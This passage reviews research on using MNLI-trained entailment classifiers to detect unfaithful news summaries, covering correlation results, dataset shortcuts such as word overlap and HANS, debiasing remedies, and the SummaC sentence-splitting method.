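The classifier was the larger version of BERT, trained on MNLI, and it took the whole article as its premise. Maynez and colleagues compared its entailment probability with five other automatic measures, including ROUGE-1, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the human judgments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

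| Measure | Faithful to the article | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (BERT trained on MNLI) | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similarity to the reference) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment easily outperforms ROUGE and BERTScore, but these are weak baselines because they compare a summary with the journalist's sentence, not with the article. 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained material that the article did not support. A summary can match one of these sentences closely by repeating the unsupported material.

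The correlation with factuality is lower partly because annotators judging factuality could consult Wikipedia and Google, and so confirm additions that weren't in the article. Such cases were fairly rare. 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful but true.

To compare the 0.431 with results from other tests, suppose that each human judgment is a simple yes or no and that a share $p$ of the summaries is faithful. The rank correlation $r$ then depends on the ROC AUC as follows:

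$$r = (\text{AUC} - 0.5)\,\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With 23% of the summaries faithful, the classifier's correlation of 0.431 corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 0.79, and ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 0.63. The classifier would score a faithful summary above an unfaithful one roughly four times out of five.

The classifier's yes-or-no labels were less impressive. It labelled 36% of the four systems' summaries as entailed, while the annotators found only 23% faithful. Even if the summaries it labelled as entailed included every faithful one, at least a third of them were unfaithful. It also labelled 20.0% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles, although the annotators found misrepresentations of the article in only 7.4%.

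Maynez and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, taking the one with the highest entailment probability. The chosen summaries were faithful 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, or about 23 more faithful summaries out of 500. The share that was either faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three systems' summaries were less like the references. Training the classifier further on the annotators' labels raised the faithful share from 31.5% to only 31.7%, though the researchers expected a larger set of labels to help more.

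They warned that a system could easily exploit the entailment measure. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a summariser that only copied that sentence would get excellent scores however poor its summaries were. They therefore recommended combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares the summary with a reference summary.

### Stronger classifiers on the same sentence pairs

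Falke and colleagues released their 373 sentence pairs, and other researchers soon used them to test newer models. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, trained the smaller versions of three pretrained models on MNLI alone, then trained them further on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), about 163,000 examples that people wrote over three rounds to try to fool existing classifiers. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, tested three MNLI classifiers, including one built on ELECTRA, another successor to BERT.

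*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a rival method, QAGS. It generates questions about a summary, answers each one once from the summary and once from the source, and scores how well the answers match.

| Checker | Training data | Tested by | Pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | Falke and colleagues | 64.1% |
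| BERT | MNLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 71.3% |
| BERT | MNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 72.3% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 78.3% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 78.6% |
| XLNet | MNLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 79.4% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | Mishra and colleagues | 81.8% |
| ELECTRA | MNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 82.0% |
| BERT | MNLI and ANLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 75.3% |
| XLNet | MNLI and ANLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 81.0% |
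| RoBERTa | MNLI and ANLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 82.6% |
| FactCC | Rule-made errors | Kryściński and colleagues | 70.0% |
| QAGS | Question answering | Wang and colleagues | 72.1% |
| People | | Falke and colleagues | 83.9% |

Much of the poor 2019 result was thus due to the pretrained model rather than to MNLI. With the same training data, ELECTRA came within seven pairs of the human score. Wang and colleagues reported that QAGS beat NLI models on this test. That was true of the 2019 classifiers, but every RoBERTa model in the table does better than QAGS.

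ANLI's contribution is harder to judge. It improved all three models, which suggests a real effect, but the gain was 15 of the 373 pairs for RoBERTa and only six for XLNet. With that many pairs, the sampling error on a score near 80% is about four points either way. Barrantes and Herudek also limited inputs to 128 tokens to save computing time, which truncated some of the training examples and may have hidden part of the benefit.

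The three BERT results differ by up to eight points even though the models were nominally trained the same way. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain why their BERT did so much better than the original. Goyal and Durrett offer a likely reason. As they trained ELECTRA on MNLI, its MNLI accuracy rose steadily, but its accuracy on the sentence pairs varied widely from one point in training to the next. Keeping the version with the best MNLI score, as is usual, can therefore produce a good or a bad checker more or less by chance. They also tried a simple rule that counts how many of a sentence's grammatical links (such as a verb and its subject) also occur in the source. This rule ordered 74.8% of the pairs correctly, more than any of the three BERTs.

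Barrantes and Herudek looked at the pairs that RoBERTa still got wrong after training on both MNLI and ANLI. In about two-thirds of them, the two probabilities were nearly equal. Only five were decisive mistakes, in which the wrong sentence scored more than ten times as high as the correct one. In one of the five, a man called Saleh describes a masked militant who appears in beheading videos, and the wrong sentence has Saleh appearing in them. In another, the two sentences differ only in whether Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance won "departmental elections" or "the departmental elections". The version without "the" is labeled false for no clear reason, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels.

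### How the conflicting results fit together

Mishra and colleagues' RoBERTa scores the correct sentence higher in 81.8% of Falke and colleagues' pairs, but its balanced accuracy on FactCC with whole articles is only 51.9%. Part of this gap comes from how the two tests are scored. The correct sentence in a pair only has to score higher than the incorrect one, while FactCC requires a single threshold that separates all the supported sentences from all the unsupported ones.

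A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow two normal curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$, then

$$\text{accuracy on pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

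An accuracy of 81.8% on pairs implies that $d$ is about 1.28, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 74% at the best threshold. Having to use a threshold would therefore lower accuracy by about eight points even if nothing else changed. RoBERTa reached 69.9% on FactCC with split articles, which is not far below 74%. Using whole articles as premises caused the remaining drop, from 69.9% to 51.9%.

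Ranking doesn't help if the premise is too long. Mishra and colleagues also had RoBERTa choose among Falke and colleagues' candidate summaries. It chose a correct summary 49.5% of the time when the premises were whole articles, about as often as a random choice would, and 66.4% of the time when the articles were split. Falke and colleagues had split their articles from the start, which helps explain why their BERT was useful for re-ranking while the one in the FactCC study was useless for yes-or-no decisions. Laban and colleagues later overturned the earlier negative findings on NLI by splitting both articles and summaries.

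Maynez and colleagues' result fits this account less well, because their classifier took whole articles and still tracked human judgments moderately well. The style of the summaries may be part of the reason. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, measured how much summarisers copy. When they trained one BERT-based system on CNN/Daily Mail, 23% of the three-word sequences in its summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 91% when they trained it on XSum. Conflicts with the source were more common in CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and invented material was more common in XSum summaries. A classifier that relies on shared words should catch inventions more easily than a false sentence made entirely of the article's own words.

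Other evidence points the opposite way. Durmus and colleagues found no significant correlation between an entailment score and human judgments on either collection, though they used the same ready-made ESIM classifier as Falke and colleagues, which was trained on SNLI. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), the correlation for entailment-based measures was about a quarter as high on XSum as on CNN/Daily Mail. One of these measures, FactCC, was trained on CNN/Daily Mail articles, so a drop on XSum's BBC articles is not surprising. None of these studies ran the same MNLI classifier on both collections, so the effect of summary style remains uncertain.

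The summariser's error rate also affects how useful a classifier appears. In Falke and colleagues' first experiment, BERT corrected 25 of the 45 wrong first choices (56%) and spoiled 10 of the 62 correct ones (16%). If these two rates stayed the same, re-ranking would have very different effects on different summarisers:

| Wrong summaries before re-ranking | Wrong summaries after |
|---|---|
| 42% | 28% |
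| 26% | 23% |
| 8% | 18% |

Re-ranking would do more harm than good if the summariser's error rate were below about 22%. In practice the rates behind this figure would change, because a more accurate summariser would also offer more accurate alternatives, so BERT would replace fewer correct summaries with incorrect ones. On XSum, by contrast, the best system was unfaithful 73% of the time, so most of the summaries that the classifier replaced were already wrong and re-ranking could do little harm.

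## Shortcuts learned from MNLI and their effect on generated text

A shortcut is a rule that labels most training pairs correctly but is not valid inference. MNLI classifiers learn at least two. One predicts a label from words in the hypothesis that often occur with that label, and the other treats a hypothesis as entailed if its words also appear in the premise. Either could explain some of these classifiers' mistakes on summaries, such as BERT's high score for the sentence about a home "built for inspection".

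### Labels that show in the hypothesis alone

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge whether they follow. Its input was little more than the words and two-word sequences in each hypothesis. It chose the right label for 53.9% of MNLI's matched test pairs, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI it reached 67.0%.

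A hypothesis can reveal its label because crowd workers had to write three hypotheses for every premise and found quick ways to do it. They often replaced a specific word with a general one for entailment, added a reason or purpose for neutral, and added a negation for contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. The earlier example about two dogs in a field comes from SNLI's guidelines for workers. Its entailed hypothesis changes "dogs" to "animals", and its neutral one adds the purpose "to catch a stick".

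To find the most telling words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The second form shows that PMI measures how much more common a label becomes when the word is present. If the word makes no difference, PMI is zero. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 79.0% of the hypotheses containing "never" in the MNLI training set are contradictions. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the PMI is log(0.79/0.333), or about 0.86 with natural logarithms.

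Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before the calculation, so that rare words could not rank highly by chance. A word that occurred 30 times, always in contradictions, would then be counted 130 times in contradictions, 100 times in entailments and 100 times in neutrals. Contradictions would make up 39% of its total count instead of 100%.

The words in the table are from Gururangan and colleagues. The phrases are from Liu and colleagues, who also counted how often each phrase appears with the label.

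| Label | Typical words in MNLI | Typical phrase | Hypotheses with the phrase that have this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | some, something, sometimes, various | "There is an" | 68.8% |
| Neutral | because, popular, many | "because he was" | 77.8% |
| Contradiction | no, never, nothing | "There are no" | 92.4% |

No single word predicts the label of many examples. Among the five words most typical of contradiction, the most frequent appears in only 7.6% of contradictions. A classifier therefore has to combine many weak clues. A detector that has learned these clues might flag a summary sentence for containing "never" or for giving a reason, regardless of the article's content.

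A high score from the hypothesis alone doesn't prove that classifiers with access to both sentences use the same clues. To check whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into an Easy set, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard set, which it got wrong. They tested three ordinary classifiers trained on MNLI. The best, a network called DIIN, scored 87.6% on Easy matched pairs and 64.1% on Hard ones.

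Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pretrained models and a stricter division into easy and hard pairs. They collected phrases that occur with one label more than 70% of the time in the training data. They counted a pair as easy if every such phrase in its hypothesis was associated with the correct label, and hard if every one was associated with a wrong label.

| Classifier trained on MNLI | All pairs | Easy | Hard | Gap |
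|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.4% | 92.7% | 54.4% | 38.3 |
| ESIM | 76.7% | 93.9% | 65.6% | 28.3 |
| BERT | 83.4% | 95.2% | 75.0% | 20.2 |
| XLNet | 86.5% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa | 87.2% | 96.5% | 81.4% | 15.1 |

The gap is less than half as large for RoBERTa as for InferSent, so stronger pretrained models depend less on these phrases. The remaining 15 points may not all come from the shortcut. If a worker mislabelled a pair whose hypothesis contains "There are no", the pair will probably end up in the hard set, and a classifier that judges it correctly will be marked wrong. Some clues are also legitimate, such as "animal" following from "dog", and a classifier should learn them.

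### Shared words mistaken for entailment

Workers sometimes wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, and Gururangan and colleagues saw a similar trend in MNLI. Complete overlap is therefore a good sign of entailment in these datasets. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether classifiers depended on this shortcut. They defined three versions of it, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs fit each version and how many break it.

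| Shortcut | Rule | Example where the rule fails | Fit | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
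| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The overlap rule is right for 89% of the training pairs it covers, and the constituent rule for 95%. The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule provide little training signal against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle these with a separate rule about negation, which leaves only 128 exceptions among 392,702 training pairs.

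McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the shortcuts work for half the pairs and fail for the rest. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that common sense alone could not reveal the answer. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, the same two categories a summary checker uses.

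All four classifiers they trained on MNLI, including BERT, chose entailment almost every time. On pairs where the shortcuts fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some of the templates:

| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "The judge called the lawyer" | "The lawyer called the judge" | 0% |
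| "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" | "The actor saw the doctor" | 39% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The doctor resigned" | 49% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The lawyer danced" | 0% |

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes probably don't come from the shortcuts.

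The 0% score on swapped subjects and objects is the most worrying result for error detection, because summarisers often attach an action to the wrong person or thing. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subject from object. They conclude that BERT probably had the necessary information, but that MNLI contained too little evidence of how to use it in inference.

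An earlier set of stress tests by Naik and colleagues (2018) included one that lowered word overlap. As McCoy and colleagues describe it, the test added "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the share of words that the two sentences have in common but leaves the correct label unchanged. Naik and colleagues also found evidence that NLI models rely on overlap. Because they altered existing MNLI pairs, their evidence does not depend on the artificial sentences in HANS.

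### What the remedies gain and lose

The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples to the training data. McCoy and colleagues retrained their classifiers on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs generated from the HANS templates, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the weaker classifiers lost between three and six points on MNLI.

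Since the new training pairs followed the same templates as the test, BERT might have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked by leaving some of them out of the training data. BERT still handled some of the missing cases, such as sentences that open with "certainly" or "probably", but failed badly on others. When the training data contained passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did, BERT scored 0% on valid pairs such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. The retrained BERT did improve on a separate dataset of comparisons between cats and dogs, by a lot on short sentences and a little on long ones.

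Another option is to remove the pairs from which models learn the shortcut. Liu and colleagues deleted training pairs whose hypotheses contained telltale phrases and retrained InferSent on the rest. With a threshold of 60%, accuracy on hard MNLI pairs rose from 54.4% to 59.7%, but it fell from 92.7% to 80.9% on easy pairs and from 70.4% to 67.5% overall. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deletion can also create new artefacts. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word becomes a sign of entailment or neutral.

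Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, kept the data and changed the training objective. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label $y$ from the premise $P$ and hypothesis $H$. They started instead from the probability of the premise given the other two, which no classifier can get right by ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

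They treated the last term as a constant. The remaining terms reward the classifier for predicting the label from both sentences and penalise it to the extent that the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. In the first version of their method, an extra output layer is trained to predict the label from the network's representation of the hypothesis, while training also alters that representation to make the prediction harder.

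In a toy example of the method, each premise and hypothesis was a single letter, and the hypothesis followed if the letters matched, but every entailed hypothesis in the training data also had a "c" attached. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied only on the "c" and scored 50% on clean data. With a strong enough penalty, the classifier scored 100%.

Real data gave much smaller gains. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. The first version of the method improved results on nine of them, including MNLI, where accuracy on matched pairs rose from 45.9% to 47.2%. The same settings lowered accuracy on SNLI by 1.3 points. Accuracy also fell by 1.8 points on the hard part of SNLI, which should have benefited because it should contain fewer artefacts. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used labelled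 examples from each dataset to choose the strength of the penalty for that dataset.

In a more recent attempt, Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small version of ELECTRA on SNLI, not MNLI. A product of experts usually multiplies the probabilities of two models, but Mathew's formula instead changes how much each training pair counts. If $c$ is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to any label, the weight of the pair before rescaling is approximately

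$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5}}$$

Pairs with an obvious clue therefore count less. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. On 150 test pairs that contained a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. Behavioural tests still showed weaknesses with numbers and negation.

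One reason for caution about these results is that the weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only classifier is, regardless of whether it is right. An entailed hypothesis containing "nobody" is a counterexample that would discourage the shortcut, yet it would also get a low weight. The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only one exactly as often as the latter is correct, and Mathew reports that accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. Mathew also labels the comparison of weighting strengths as simulated.

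New data need not be cleaner. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's premises. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone:

| Writer of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
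|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, slightly more than for SNLI. But GPT-4's sentences were repetitive, and "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them. The sentences also had artefacts similar to those in human-written ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, compared with 72% on SNLI. These models date from 2023, and newer ones or more careful prompts might produce more varied sentences. Another way to discourage shortcuts is to have people write examples that fool a trained classifier, but ANLI, which was made this way, brought only modest gains on Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs.

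### Meaning-changing edits to news sentences

Summarisers do make errors that consist almost entirely of the source's own words. One article reported that people increasingly use outdoor space for barbecues and hot tubs rather than for tending flowers, but its summary read "these days we are increasingly using outdoor space for tending flowers". A checker that relied on shared words would accept this sentence, and FactCC did accept it. But FactCC was not trained on MNLI, so a checker can make this kind of mistake without MNLI training.

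The example comes from Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, who tested six checkers on sentences with deliberate changes. Three were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained on MNLI alone with the neutral pairs removed. The others were FactCC, the question-answering checker FEQA, and DAE, Goyal and Durrett's checker, which judges each grammatical link in a sentence separately. Programs made four kinds of change:

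- They replaced a verb or adjective with its antonym, which makes the sentence unsupported.
- They altered numbers and dates, sometimes keeping the sentence true.
- They replaced names with others from the article, or shortened them harmlessly.
- They deleted clauses or prepositional phrases, on the assumption that what remains is still supported.

The clearest test used sentences copied word for word from news articles, along with versions altered by swapping in antonyms. The articles support all of the original sentences and almost none of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy on each set, but the table shows the share of sentences that a checker accepts, which is easier to interpret. The balanced accuracy in the last column can be calculated from the other two figures.

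| Checker | Training data | Accepts original | Accepts antonym version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | 76.5% | 71.5% | 52.5% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 92.9% | 87.6% | 52.6% |
| ELECTRA | MNLI | 79.7% | 73.8% | 53.0% |
| DAE | Generated paraphrases | 67.0% | 65.2% | 50.9% |
| FactCC | Rule-made errors | 72.5% | 65.1% | 53.7% |
| FEQA | Question answering | 81.0% | 72.2% | 54.4% |

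Replacing a word with its opposite hardly affected the verdicts. In a manual check of 50 antonym versions, 10% had the wrong label, so a few of the acceptances are correct, but far too few to affect the conclusion. MNLI classifiers would be expected to fail this way if they relied on shared words. However, the three checkers trained on other data did about as badly, so it is difficult to attribute the failure to MNLI.

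The overlap shortcut does not explain the whole table either. A classifier that accepted any sentence made of the article's words would accept every original, but BERT rejected nearly a quarter of them. Input length is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues tested each sentence against an entire article, and the articles averaged about 780 tokens, but BERT can process only 512. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy on FactCC was also close to 50% when Mishra and colleagues gave it whole articles, and rose to 69.9% when they split the articles. Chen and colleagues did not run the antonym test on split articles, so their results cannot separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the long premise.

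The changes to names show more clearly that training data matters. FactCC classified 83.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 38.3% for BERT trained on MNLI. Both models started from BERT, but FactCC's training data included sentences with exchanged names. The data did not include antonym substitutions, and FactCC was almost as weak as the other models on those. As with HANS, training on one kind of counterexample did not teach the model a general rule.

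All three MNLI classifiers did slightly better on the article sentences shortened by deletion than on the originals. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because MNLI already contains many hypotheses that leave out details. The overlap shortcut would produce the same result, because a shortened sentence still consists of the article's words. Accepting such sentences is usually right in summarisation, but not when the missing words are "if" or "rather than".

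### Whether the shortcuts cause errors on real summaries

Deliberate changes to text show what a checker can miss, but not how often the same weakness causes errors in practice. Chen and colleagues examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes on real summary sentences and found a wide range of causes. In the most common type, at 31.4%, FactCC rejected a supported sentence because the sentence left out a detail, the opposite of the error expected from the overlap shortcut. Another 17.0% involved different ways of naming the same person, and 12.4% involved a replaced verb, adjective or noun.

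They also tried to repair the weakness by retraining FactCC on half of its original data, with and without 34,912 deliberately changed sentences. The first row of the table uses antonym versions of article sentences, and the other rows use real summary sentences that people had labelled.

| Test set | Without changed sentences | With changed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym versions | 27.4% | 86.0% |
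| FactCC test set | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Falke and colleagues' summaries | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| QAGS summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Maynez and colleagues' summaries (XSum) | 65.4% | 69.9% |

The gain was nearly 59 points on artificial errors but at most 4.5 points on real ones. Few real errors may depend on the weaknesses that the new sentences corrected. Accuracy may also understate the benefit. About 88% of the sentences in the FactCC test set are supported, so a checker could catch many more errors there without its accuracy changing much. The gain was largest on the XSum summaries, 92% of which are unsupported.

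Stronger evidence that reliance on copied text causes errors comes from Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They took human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN/Daily Mail and compared them with a measure called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density says nothing about whether a particular statement is true, but it predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. Both checkers tracked density more closely than they tracked people:

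| Checker | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

A partial correlation estimates how much a checker adds once density is known. If $c$, $h$ and $d$ stand for the checker, the human ratings and density, it is

$$r_{ch \cdot d} = \frac{r_{ch} - r_{cd}\,r_{hd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cd}^2)(1 - r_{hd}^2)}}$$

Suppose density's correlation with the human ratings is also 0.38. The partial correlation, controlling for density, is then about 0.15 for DAE and 0.18 for FactCC. Much of their apparent ability to detect errors could therefore come from giving higher scores to summaries that copy.

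That preference is fairly harmless when summarisers differ greatly in how much they copy, because copying usually keeps a summary faithful. It causes problems when comparing summarisers that rephrase a lot but are still mostly faithful. The table shows how often each measure picked the more faithful of two summarisers, first among all 16 and then within this group.

| Measure | All summarisers | Faithful systems that copy little |
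|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC (BERT) | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC's data, ELECTRA | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The last two rows are close to a controlled experiment. Durmus and colleagues trained ELECTRA twice on FactCC's rule-made errors. The second time, they added an output for predicting density and adjusted the network to make that prediction fail. Accuracy within the difficult group more than doubled, which is good evidence that dependence on copying had caused many of the wrong rankings. However, the group is only part of a set of 16 systems, so the percentages are based on few comparisons, and 59.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

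Neither FactCC nor DAE was trained on MNLI, so the experiment shows that overlap can mislead a checker but not that MNLI caused the problem. Durmus and colleagues also tested a checker of chatbot replies called MNLI+Adv, whose name suggests that it was trained on MNLI plus adversarial examples. Its scores correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgments (0.37). This is the same pattern, but they did not retrain this checker to ignore density, so the cause remains uncertain. A direct test would run McCoy and colleagues' two versions of BERT, trained with and without the counterexamples, on Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, but none of these studies did this. The overlap shortcut is therefore a plausible explanation for MNLI classifiers' errors on summaries, though only its effect on HANS is well established.

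### Surface cues in newer checkers

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran similar tests on six checkers, mostly with text written by large language models. SummaC-Conv, a version of Laban and colleagues' checker, adds a trained layer to an entailment classifier, so its results do not describe MNLI training alone. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models fine-tuned to score text. QuestEval compares answers to questions, and the sixth checker is a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

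They first trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Examples it confidently got right counted as easy, and those it confidently got wrong counted as hard. All six checkers did worse on the hard examples, and SummaC-Conv and QuestEval dropped the most. This is consistent with the checkers relying on surface cues, but it is weak evidence by itself, because examples with wrong human labels are likely to be counted as hard, where they lower every checker's score.

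A second test used summaries in which people had corrected the factual errors with as few changes as possible. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise after the corrections, but they rose when Ramprasad and Wallace added the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" to the end of a summary. Adding the phrase raised the scores of the fine-tuned and entailment-based checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as genuine corrections raised the scores of checkers that responded to them. In one case, adding a sentence saying that the summary entails the information in the document raised AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76.

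Averaging may explain part of this effect. SummaC-Conv averages the scores of a summary's sentences, so adding a high-scoring sentence raises the summary's score even if the checker scores every sentence correctly. But averaging cannot explain why the empty phrase by itself scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. MNLI's entailed hypotheses tend to be vague, and a classifier that had learned to favour vague wording might produce this result, but nobody has traced SummaC-Conv's scores to such a preference.

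GPT-4o-mini was the least affected by the added phrases and by harmless rewording, but its own knowledge of the world sometimes outweighed the source. Ramprasad and Wallace found this using an existing dataset of Wikipedia articles altered to support false statements. For these articles, a faithful summary had to repeat the false statement rather than give the true fact. GPT-4o-mini scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate.

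## Splitting the text into sentences and combining the scores

Laban and colleagues argued in 2021 that the near-chance results of 2019 came from giving NLI classifiers much longer texts than those in their training data. Their example was a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. When an NLI classifier processed both texts in full, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When it compared one article sentence with one summary sentence at a time, the unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04.

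### From a grid of scores to a single score

The simpler version of their method, SummaC-ZS ("ZS" stands for zero-shot), needs no training beyond that of the classifier. It scores a summary with the formula from Falke and colleagues' re-ranking, which takes the highest entailment probability of each summary sentence against any source sentence and averages these maxima.

The example produces this grid of entailment probabilities:

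| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The three maxima average 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, the score would be 0.985.

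Laban and colleagues combined this formula with stronger classifiers, thresholds for yes-or-no decisions and a much broader test.

Their other version, SummaC-Conv, addresses a weakness of the maximum, which depends on a single cell of the grid. One freak score can clear an unsupported sentence. SummaC-Conv uses the whole column instead, by sorting its scores into bins and counting them. With five bins of width 0.2, the first column above (0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00) becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The actual method has 50 bins. A convolutional layer, which here amounts to a list of 50 weights, turns the counts into a score for summary sentence $j$:

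$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{b=1}^{50} w_b\, h_{bj}$$

Here $h_{bj}$ is the number of source sentences whose score falls in bin $b$, and $w_b$ is the weight of that bin. The summary's score is again the average over its sentences. The weights are learned from 10,000 of the rule-made examples used to train FactCC.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets with a total of 5,212 test summaries. Average balanced accuracy was 74.4% for SummaC-Conv and 72.1% for SummaC-ZS, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method, the question-answering checker QuestEval. For these results, both versions used a classifier trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset of claims paired with slightly different versions of Wikipedia sentences.

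The scores behind these averages vary widely. SummaC-Conv reached 89.5% on FactCC's test set but only 66.4% on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries and 62.7% on a dataset called Polytope. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that the Polytope score is low because the dataset's labels also count omissions as errors. An entailment check cannot detect omissions, because an article entails an incomplete summary just as well as a complete one.

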